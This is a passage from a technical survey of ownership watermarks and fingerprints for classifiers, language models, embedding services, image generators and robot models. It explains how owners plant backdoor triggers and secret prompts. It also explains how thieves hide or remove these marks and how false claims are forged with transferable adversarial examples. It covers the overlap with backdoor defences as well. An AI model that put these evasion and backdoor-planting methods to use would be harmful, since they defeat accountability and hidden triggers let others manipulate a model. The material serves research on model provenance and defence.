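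*Entangled Watermarks* describes a way to train a network so that it uses much the same neurons to recognise the trigger and the target class. A copy has to imitate the original's answers on the target class, so it tends to learn the response to the trigger too, even if no query contained the trigger. Removing that response should also make the copy worse at its ordinary task. The paper reports that the watermark survives this kind of copying and that defences against backdoors do not remove it. But Lukas and colleagues later included it among the eleven schemes they tested, and at least one of their removal methods worked against it.

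### Hiding the watermark from its owner

A thief who offers the model only as an online service controls every answer the owner sees. In *Have You Stolen My Model?*, Hitaj and Mancini (2018) studied two ways to use this control without removing the watermark.

In one evasion attack, the thief steals several models from different owners and returns the answer that most of them give. The models usually agree on ordinary inputs. On one owner's trigger image, only that owner's model has learned the assigned label, so the others can outvote it. Hitaj and Mancini trained seven MNIST networks, each with its own ten trigger images. On average, an owner could confirm at most 25.5% of their trigger labels when all seven networks voted, and 34% when three did.

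This attack looks stronger than it is because each trigger set was small. With ten images, 34% is three or four matches, and an unrelated network would match at least three about 7% of the time. With 100 images, an unrelated network would almost never reach the 34 matches that the same rate would give. For seven ImageNet models, Hitaj and Mancini reported a rate of around 15%. With 1,000 classes, 15 matches out of 100 would be overwhelming evidence, provided the owner had drawn the labels at random. The vote therefore defeats an owner who has few trigger images or insists on a high match rate, but not one who sets the threshold according to how many matches chance would produce.

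The other method needs only one stolen model. The thief uses features from the stolen network to train a small detector that separates ordinary photographs from likely trigger images. Refusing to answer a suspicious query might alert the owner, so the thief's service returns a random label. Detectors built on five ImageNet networks were between 93.0% and 95.8% accurate.

Some trigger images would still get past such a detector. If five out of 100 did, and the model gave all five their assigned labels, an unrelated model with 1,000 classes would match at least five of the 100 labels less than once in ten million tests. The detector also sometimes misclassifies an ordinary photograph as a trigger and returns a random label, which would make the service worse for the thief's customers. Hitaj and Mancini do not account for these false alarms when they infer that the service would remain good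 because the stolen model is good.

The owner can make detection harder by using triggers that resemble ordinary inputs, such as a normal photograph with a small sticker. But in the tests of WILD, ownership proofs that used stickers were easier to remove than those that used unrelated images. Proofs that use abstract images are harder to remove, partly because the images are so unlike the rest of the data, but that difference also makes them easier to recognise.

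### Claiming a model that nobody stole

A low threshold helps the owner catch a thief who hides most of the watermark, but it also makes false claims easier. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a dishonest claimant who registers a trigger set before the victim's model exists.

The claimant trains a model F on data similar to what other developers are likely to use. For an image x and a wrong label y', the claimant looks for a small change r that minimises

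L(F(x + r), y') + α‖r‖

where L is the loss, ‖r‖ is the size of the change and α controls how strongly large changes count against it. The result is an adversarial example, and many adversarial examples transfer, meaning that they also fool models trained separately on similar data. The claimant registers a set of them as if it were a watermark. When another company later releases a model for the same task, that model gives many of the registered wrong answers, and the claimant accuses the company of theft.

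This claim can pass every check in Adi and colleagues' scheme, because the labels are wrong for their images, the commitments are valid and the date is genuine. The early date does not protect the victim, because the claimant can make the trigger set without seeing the victim's model. Registration proves when someone made the trigger set, but not how they chose the images. The calculation of chance matches does not protect the victim either, because it assumes that an unrelated model has no particular tendency to give the assigned labels.

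Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes that verify ownership with a secret set of inputs and tested false claims against several well-known ones. They report that false claims succeeded against every scheme they tested, with models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and with Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, Rekognition. Entangled watermarks are somewhat harder to claim falsely because all the triggers must produce the same label, and an adversarial example transfers less well when the claimant cannot choose the easiest wrong label to reach.

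The outcome also depends on the judge's threshold. Suppose three independent models match 8%, 10% and 12% of a trigger set, and three extracted copies match 60%, 70% and 80%. A threshold of 12%, the highest independent result, would catch nearly every thief but make false claims easy. A threshold of 60%, the lowest result from a copy, would stop more false claims but let a thief escape by weakening the watermark slightly. Liu and colleagues consider the average of all six results, here 40%, the most sensible choice in practice. At that threshold, a false claim with 45% matches would still succeed.

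A judge could probably expose such a claim by running the registered trigger set on several models known to be independent. If those models match it too, a match is not evidence of theft. The judge would need suitable models and would have to test each claimant's own images instead of using one threshold for all claims.

Ownership proofs can also be forged with methods that plant nothing in the model. One such method, model fingerprinting, identifies a model by its existing answers to specially chosen inputs. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that a dishonest developer can register transferable fingerprints and use them to falsely claim ownership of independent models.

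### A chain of hashes

Choi and colleagues designed ChainMarks to take the choice of trigger images out of the claimant's hands. The owner picks a secret key K and applies a one-way function F, such as a cryptographic hash, again and again:

B_L = F(K), then B_(i−1) = F(B_i) for each earlier trigger

Each B is a block of random-looking data in the format of an input image, so the triggers look like noise. Their labels come from the owner's digital signature, written as a number with one digit per trigger. With ten classes, the digits run from 0 to 9, and each digit is the label of its trigger.

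A claimant who alters one of these images to fool a model breaks the chain, because the altered image is no longer the hash of the next one. The usual search for adversarial examples makes many small adjustments guided by their effects, but a hash changes unpredictably with every adjustment, so the claimant can only try different keys and hope one works. This should also block claims registered in advance, which depend on altering the images in the same way.

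The chain also lets an owner prove ownership more than once. If the owner reveals B_20, anyone can compute B_19 down to B_1, but not B_21. So the owner can use 20 triggers in one dispute and keep the rest for later.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ChainMarks resisted forgery, while the abstract-image watermark and the three watermarks proposed by Molloy and colleagues did not. It lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points on each dataset. ChainMarks improved much less on resistance to removal. Of 16 removal methods, only transfer learning defeated it. Transfer learning also defeated the abstract images, as did one other method on CIFAR-10, training with a penalty on large weights. After the attacks on CIFAR-10, ChainMarks networks still gave the assigned label to an average of 67% of triggers, compared with 69% for abstract images. The team did not test a service that screens its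 queries, and a detector would probably recognise ChainMarks' noise images easily.

The threshold also needs correction. Choi and colleagues say that 14 matches out of 100 prove ownership of a CIFAR-10 model, because guessing would produce that many less than once in ten million attempts. But when they gave ten million random inputs to a CIFAR-10 network, it put 99.6% of them in a single class. An unmarked network would therefore give almost every trigger the same label, and the number of matches would be roughly the number of times that label occurs in the signature.

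Their calculation takes this number to be about ten, which is right on average, but in a random signature of 100 digits, a given digit occurs 14 or more times in about one case in eight. An unmarked model could therefore pass the test quite often, whichever key the claimant used. Requiring 30 matches, as in the earlier example with random labels, solves the problem. A marked network would usually still pass, since the average after removal attempts was 67%.

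### The conflict with backdoor defences

An honest customer who downloads a model from a stranger may want to remove any backdoor before using it. If the model has a watermark, the customer cannot easily tell it from a malicious backdoor, and a successful repair may destroy the owner's proof of ownership. The owner could then no longer trace the model if someone later stole it from the customer.

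Research on the two problems overlaps for the same reason. Lukas and colleagues include fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse among their methods for removing watermarks, and Shafieinejad and colleagues based their removal method partly on fine-pruning. Improving either defence could make watermarks less useful, and a technique that makes watermarks harder to remove could help an attacker plant a more durable backdoor. For example, entangled watermarks resist backdoor defences, which would be just as useful to an attacker.

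Backdoor defences conflict most with watermarks that use a sticker or a noise pattern, because these work in the same way as malicious triggers. They conflict less with watermarks that use a set of unrelated images with random labels, since such a set gives Neural Cleanse no single trigger to find and is of little use to an attacker. A defence could therefore concentrate on patterns that work on any input and leave this second kind of watermark largely intact. General repair methods, such as fine-tuning at a high learning rate, do not target one kind over the other.

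### Evidence for a judge

The "judge" in these schemes is whoever runs the verification protocol. A real court would have to decide how much weight to give the result, and would probably need to know about the failures described above.

Liu and colleagues argue that the judge must set the threshold before receiving any claim, which requires training a model, making a trigger set and observing how independent models and copies respond. This is a lot of work for a small image classifier and could be impractical for a model that cost millions to train. A neutral expert could do it, but the parties would have to trust the expert with secret triggers and perhaps the weights.

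The judge also needs unrelated models for comparison. These are easy to find for a common task such as recognising everyday objects, but for a specialised commercial task the only models may be the owner's and the suspect's.

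## Ownership backdoors in language, image-generation and robot models

Testing ownership of a classifier is simple because the classifier picks one label from a short list, and the owner only has to count matches. A language model can word the same answer in thousands of ways, an image generator produces a new picture each time, and a robot model produces a sequence of movements. For these models, the owner also has to decide what counts as a match and find out how often an unrelated model would produce one.

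This is especially hard for robots, because two well-trained models will pick up the same bowl in much the same way. In *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared robot models by their responses to a set of test inputs. On a scale where identical models score 1, a fine-tuned copy scored 0.9989 and a model without the watermark scored 0.9979, a difference of 0.001 that a judge could hardly rely on.

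People also rarely use these models exactly as published. They fine-tune them, merge their weights with those of other models, or build them into apps that add their own instructions and filters. An ownership proof therefore has to keep working after honest users change the model, and the owner may be able to query the model only through someone else's software.

### Secret prompts with fixed replies

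For a language model, the closest equivalent of a trigger set is a list of secret prompts, each with a reply that an unrelated model would be unlikely to give. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on 11 models. A short round of instruction tuning teaches the model to produce a chosen text when a private key appears in the prompt. The method is the same as in the poisoned language models described earlier, but here the owner plants the backdoor. Xu and colleagues reported that the backdoor did not affect normal behaviour and survived parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which the user trains only a small number of weights.

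An owner needs many such prompts, because anyone who sees one in a dispute can block it afterwards. An owner who gives each customer a differently marked copy needs even more. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) planted 24,576 prompts, about a hundred times as many as earlier schemes, in Llama-3.1-8B without making it less useful. They chose replies that were unlikely but still plausible for the model, so learning them changed the model little. The replies survived fine-tuning on standard instruction data.

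Because the replies are plausible, an unrelated model may sometimes give one by chance. If it does so for 1% of the prompts, a single match is weak evidence of ownership, but five or more matches out of ten would happen only about once in 40 million tests. With thousands of prompts available, the owner can easily use ten per test.

Most early robustness tests covered changes that ordinary users make. A dishonest host can also screen prompts and alter replies, as Hitaj and Mancini found for classifiers. Nasery, Contente and colleagues designed attacks for this situation in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), and completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. A fingerprint's survival through fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that an owner can use its secret prompt to expose a determined thief.

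### Marked embeddings

Some companies sell embeddings instead of text. The customer sends a text and receives a vector that represents its meaning, which is useful for search. A thief can collect many of these vectors and train a copy of the model on them. As with classifiers, the copy would not learn a secret response that none of the thief's queries triggered.

EmbMarker, which Peng, Yi and colleagues proposed in *Are You Copying My Model?* (2023), puts the watermark into ordinary answers. The owner picks a secret set of moderately common words and a secret target vector t. If a text has the embedding e, the service returns a vector in the direction of

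(1 − q) e + q t

where q grows with the number of secret words in the text, up to a maximum of 1. If four secret words are enough to reach the maximum, a text with one of them gets a q of 0.25. The words have to be common enough to appear in the thief's queries but rare enough that most customers receive nearly unchanged vectors.

A copy trained on these vectors also learns to shift its own vectors towards t when a text contains the secret words. To test a suspect service, the owner sends it texts with and without those words and checks whether the vectors for the texts with them lie closer to t. The drawback is that honest customers receive slightly distorted vectors whenever their texts contain the words.

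### A trigger that changes the reasoning

A fixed reply is easy for a host to filter out. *R-CoT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a trigger that changes how a language model reasons. When the trigger appears in a maths problem, the model adds unnecessary checks to its written reasoning but should still reach the same answer.

They trained the model by reinforcement learning, without showing it examples of the extra checks. For each problem x, the model writes K attempts y₁ to y_K, and a program gives each one a reward R. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, whether the output has the right format, and whether the extra checks appear in the right place when they should. Training minimises

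−(1/K) × sum over i of (R(yᵢ) − b) log π(yᵢ | x)

where b is the average reward of the K attempts and π is the probability that the model assigns to an attempt. If four attempts earn 3, 1, 1 and 3 points, the average is 2, so training makes the two 3-point attempts more likely and the others less likely.

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both models added the checks to at least 99.8% of problems with the trigger and to none without it. On problems without the trigger, they were also 0.1 to 2.9 points more accurate than the models without the watermark, perhaps because the training consisted of maths problems.

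Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the marked models on different shares of another maths dataset. The table shows how often the trigger still produced the checks, and how often the models solved the problems containing the trigger.

| Share of dataset used | Llama: checks appear | Llama: correct answers | Qwen: checks appear | Qwen: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 83.8% | 100% | 87.7% |
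| 10% | 97.6% | 80.5% | 98.0% | 85.0% |
| 40% | 97.9% | 76.3% | 98.4% | 85.6% |
| 80% | 95.7% | 70.4% | 98.5% | 86.8% |
| 100% | 97.2% | 64.4% | 98.4% | 85.3% |

The watermark lasted better than Llama's ability to solve the problems. However, both datasets consist of maths problems, so these results do not show whether the watermark would survive fine-tuning for conversation or programming.

The experiments also do not separate the trigger's effect on the behaviour from that of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. In training, every problem with the trigger came with a special system prompt, and every other problem came with an ordinary one. The owner uses the special system prompt again during verification.

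One robustness test adds to this doubt. Zhang and colleagues disguised the trigger with invisible characters or look-alike letters, and the checks still appeared more than 90% of the time. They count this as resistance to attack, but we would expect the same result if the system prompt caused most of the checks. They report no test in which a model without the watermark received the same prompt and trigger. Such a model might add the checks because its instructions encourage them, and an owner could then falsely accuse its developer of theft. The owner also cannot set the system prompt if the thief has built the model into an app that supplies its own.

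### A watermark for image generators

A text-to-image model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the prompt appears. Earlier watermarks for these models relied on an unusual word in the prompt. In WatermarkDM, for example, the word makes the model draw a particular picture, and in SleeperMark it makes the model hide a string of bits in the output. A host that screens prompts can notice the word.

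*Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using no trigger. It trains the model so that its pictures of cats still look like cats to people, but a private classifier tends to label them as dogs. Strictly speaking, this isn't a backdoor, because the mark is present whenever someone asks for a cat, and the secret is the classifier rather than the input.

The classifier is itself an image generator. It adds noise η to a picture x and tries to predict that noise with the help of a caption y. A better prediction means that the caption fits better. If E(x, y) is the average squared prediction error, the classifier's probability for caption y is

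exp(−E(x, y)) / sum over all captions c of exp(−E(x, c))

If the error is 1.0 with the caption "cat" and 0.8 with "dog", the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 55%, the level Qi and colleagues aimed for. A second term in the training loss keeps the marked model's pictures close to the original's.

In the main experiments, the researchers marked Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used an unmodified copy as the classifier. The classifier selected the owner's chosen wrong answer for about 12.5% of an unmarked model's pictures and all of the marked model's. The statistical test for ownership required at least 42.6%. Marking the model raised a standard measure of image quality, on which lower is better, only from 25.2 to 25.9.

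Eleven other unmarked models also failed the test, as they should. Among them, nine fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion scored between 10% and 13%. SDXL, a larger model from the same family, scored 31%, much closer to the threshold. If these eleven were a random sample of unrelated models, we could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 24% of such models would pass.

### What the Cert-LAS certificate guarantees

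Like the certified classifier watermark described earlier, Cert-LAS repeatedly adds random noise to a model's weights and averages the model's behaviour. This guarantees that the watermark survives a thief's changes if they are small enough.

Qi and colleagues add more noise to the layers that fine-tuning changes most. If a thief changes the weights of layer l by δ_l and the noise in that layer has standard deviation σ_l, the size of the whole change is

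r = √( sum over all layers of ‖δ_l‖² / σ_l² )

A simplified version of their result shows how the guarantee works. Suppose that, with probability at least P, a noisy copy of the marked model produces the wrong answer for at least a share s of its pictures. After a change of size r, the average share is still at least

s × Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − r)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. If s is 90% and P is 95%, a change of size 1 leaves at least 67%, which is above the threshold of 42.6%. A change of size 2 leaves only 33%, so the guarantee no longer holds. The watermark might still survive, but the mathematics does not promise it.

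The largest change that Qi and colleagues could certify was 1.68 times their standard noise level of 0.01, which is a Euclidean distance of roughly 0.017 across all the weights. With the same amount of noise in every layer, the limit was at most 0.81 times the standard level. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has about 860 million weights in its main network, so a thief who changed each of them by one millionth would exceed even the larger limit, and normal fine-tuning almost certainly does too.

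The evidence that the watermark resists larger changes therefore comes from experiments. Qi and colleagues changed the weights in the direction that would damage each watermark most. The next table shows how often they still detected it, using a threshold meant to allow one false alarm in a million.

| Distance moved | WatermarkDM | SleeperMark | Cert-LAS, queries only | Cert-LAS, noise added to weights |
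|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 86.1% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 98.4% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96.5% |

These distances are about 12 to 48 times the certified limit, so Cert-LAS far exceeded its guarantee, but only when the verifier had a copy of the weights and could add noise to them. When the owner could only query the model, the smallest attack removed Cert-LAS completely, while SleeperMark was almost unaffected.

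The attack on Cert-LAS trained the model against the owner's own classifier, which a real thief would have to obtain or guess. Guessing may not be difficult if the owner uses a public model, as Qi and colleagues did, so an owner should probably choose a less obvious one. The mark disappeared when they tried to verify it with a different classifier, so a thief who guessed wrong would have no mark to train against.

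Cert-LAS remained detectable after fine-tuning by users who were not trying to remove it, even without added noise. After 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on four datasets, its detection rate was at least 98.7%, compared with at least 98.4% for SleeperMark and zero for WatermarkDM.

In these tests of Cert-LAS, though, the true false-alarm rate could be higher than promised. The calculation compares the suspect model's pictures with those of one unmarked reference model to test whether the classifier's confidence differs consistently. Two unrelated models can also differ consistently, as SDXL's 31% against the reference model's 12.5% suggests.

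Qi and colleagues assume that a trusted authority can obtain the suspect model's weights, for example through a legal request. This is a much stronger assumption than black-box verification requires. They can also offer black-box verification, but only without the certificate.

### Checking a robot model without moving the robot

Vision-language-action models control a robot directly from camera images and a written instruction. For the robot arms that Sun and colleagues studied, each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. A conventional backdoor could make the arm move wrongly when the trigger is present, which could injure someone even during a legitimate ownership test.

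Sun and colleagues designed a scheme called GuardVLA to avoid this. The owner hides a secret message in the training images as a faint pattern but leaves the correct movements unchanged, so the model never learns a wrong movement. The training still leaves traces in how the model processes images.

To read these traces, the owner trains a replacement projector (the part that passes visual information to the language model) and a classifier that takes the place of the component that produces movements. During verification, the owner swaps both into the suspect model, which then outputs a probability that it contains the watermark instead of a command to the robot.

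The owner trains these components on three models: the marked one, a clean one, and one trained on images with random messages. The model with random messages prevents the classifier from responding to just any hidden pattern. Part of the training loss is

max(0, d(clean, random) − d(clean, marked) + 0.5)

where d is the distance between two models' outputs from the new projector. If the clean model is 0.2 from the random-message model and 0.4 from the marked one, the loss is 0.3. Once the marked model is 0.9 away, the loss is zero. The projector thus learns to separate the marked model from the other two.

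All the experiments took place in simulation, with tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The table gives average success rates over four groups of tasks, and the probability the classifier assigned to the watermark.

| Model | Success without watermark | Success with watermark | Watermark probability, marked model | Highest probability, unmarked models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 96.1% | 99.7% to 100% | 0.60% |
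| VLA-Adapter | 95.2% | 96.0% | 99.9% to 100% | 0.50% |
| π0.5 | 95.9% | 96.9% | 99.9% | 0.03% |

The watermark also survived fine-tuning on a different group of tasks and on images from one camera instead of two. When Sun and colleagues reduced the precision of the weights to four bits, the watermark detection rate stayed at nearly 100%, although the model's task success rate fell from 96.8% to 86.4%.

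Two of the other removal tests were fairly mild. In one, a student model learned from a marked teacher, but the student started as a copy of the same marked model and trained for only 400 steps. This is little evidence of whether the watermark would survive if a thief trained a new model on the original's behaviour. In the other, the attacker trained the model to fool the owner's detector, but gave that goal only a hundredth of the weight of the ordinary task. The watermark might not survive if a thief gave that goal more weight.

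### Can the detector be trusted?

A large enough detector can learn to recognise particular models instead of the watermark. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without the new projector, it gave an official clean model a 98% probability of being watermarked. With the projector, the probability for clean models fell to 0.01%. They tested few independently trained models, so this result may not hold for others.

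The projector and classifier together have 427 million weights, so a dishonest claimant with access to someone else's model could probably train them to output "watermarked" for that model. As with trigger sets, the owner should therefore commit to both components before releasing the model, and a judge should test them on unrelated models.

Verification also requires the suspected thief's cooperation. Sun and colleagues point out that the owner needs access only to the relevant parts of the model, not all the weights. But a suspect is unlikely to let an accuser replace components inside a robot's control system, so the test would probably require a court order or a neutral inspector.

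In an extension, Sun and colleagues attached a different movement component instead of the classifier, and the marked model followed visibly different paths from the unmarked ones. A judge may find a strange movement easier to understand than a probability. But this version brings back the danger that the main scheme avoids, so running it only in simulation would be sensible.

### A hidden behaviour that others might use

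An ownership backdoor is still a hidden behaviour, and people other than its owner may learn how to activate it. Li and Liu (2025) object in *WGLE* that leaking such a watermark also gives others a way to manipulate the model.

The harm an outsider could do with an ownership backdoor depends on what its trigger does. A secret prompt that produces a meaningless reply gives an outsider little to exploit. R-CoT's trigger should leave answers correct, but it lengthens the model's reasoning, so someone could use it to waste the provider's computing power. Cert-LAS has no trigger. To misuse GuardVLA, someone would need to replace parts of the robot's software, and a person with that much access could cause harm without a watermark.

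The objection is strongest for the sticker and noise watermarks described earlier, because one pattern works on any input and only the owner's secrecy prevents misuse. Choosing a harmless response reduces the danger, but customers who agree to one undisclosed behaviour still have to trust that the owner planted no others, since they cannot easily check.

### Watermarks without planted errors

Graph neural networks classify items using the connections between them. In a graph of bank accounts, for example, each account is a node and each payment link is an edge. Earlier watermarks taught these networks to mislabel nodes that carry a secret pattern. Li and Liu designed WGLE to watermark the networks without teaching them any wrong answers.

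Li and Liu use pairs of connected nodes instead. Each pair encodes one bit, which depends on whether the distance between the nodes' input features is larger or smaller than the distance between the network's predictions for them. The owner selects edges in a secret graph and fine-tunes the network so that these bits form a chosen string. For example, if two accounts have a feature distance of 0.6, the network could encode either bit by giving them predictions 0.2 or 0.8 apart, while labelling both accounts correctly.

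If the owner draws 32 bits at random, an unrelated network would match all of them only about once in four billion tries. These bits can also identify the customer who received the copy, so one query can reveal both that a model is stolen and who leaked it. With the older backdoors, the owner would need a separate trigger graph for each customer and have to try them all.

Li and Liu tested WGLE, which avoids planted errors, on six datasets and six network designs. They report perfect verification and an average accuracy loss of 0.85%, compared with 0.57% for a backdoor watermark called WGB. WGLE took about half as much computing time as WGB. Copies trained on a marked network's outputs also carried the WGLE watermark, but not the WGB one.

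WGLE cannot be applied to texts or images, because it depends on edges, which they do not have. The owner also needs the network's predicted probabilities to measure distances between predictions. A service that returned only labels, or rounded its probabilities heavily, could hide much of the watermark.

### Recognising a model by its natural behaviour

Model fingerprinting relies on natural similarities between a copy and the original, without planting anything. The language-model schemes above use the same word for planted prompts. Fingerprinting based on natural similarities creates no new behaviour for an attacker to find, and Li and Liu add that it resists model extraction well, since a copy trained on a model's answers tends to behave like that model.

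It is hard to decide how similar two models must be before one counts as a copy, because independently trained models for the same task can also resemble each other, especially after someone has modified them. Li and Liu found that RBOVG, a fingerprinting method for graph networks, wrongly identified some independent models as copies after heavy pruning, which removes many of a network's weights. WGLE made no such errors in the same test. RBOVG also lowered accuracy by 2.37% and took about 20 times as much computing time as WGLE. These comparisons come from WGLE's designers, but Yang, Sun and colleagues also found false matches when they compared independently trained soft prompts.

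Natural behaviour was an even poorer guide to ownership for robot models. Besides the similarity scores of about 0.998, Sun and colleagues tested inputs altered to cause errors in the protected model. These caused errors 52.3% of the time in that model, 76.2% in a clean one and 88.7% in a fine-tuned copy. Because the clean model scored higher than the protected model, an owner relying on this test could have wrongly accused the clean model's developer.
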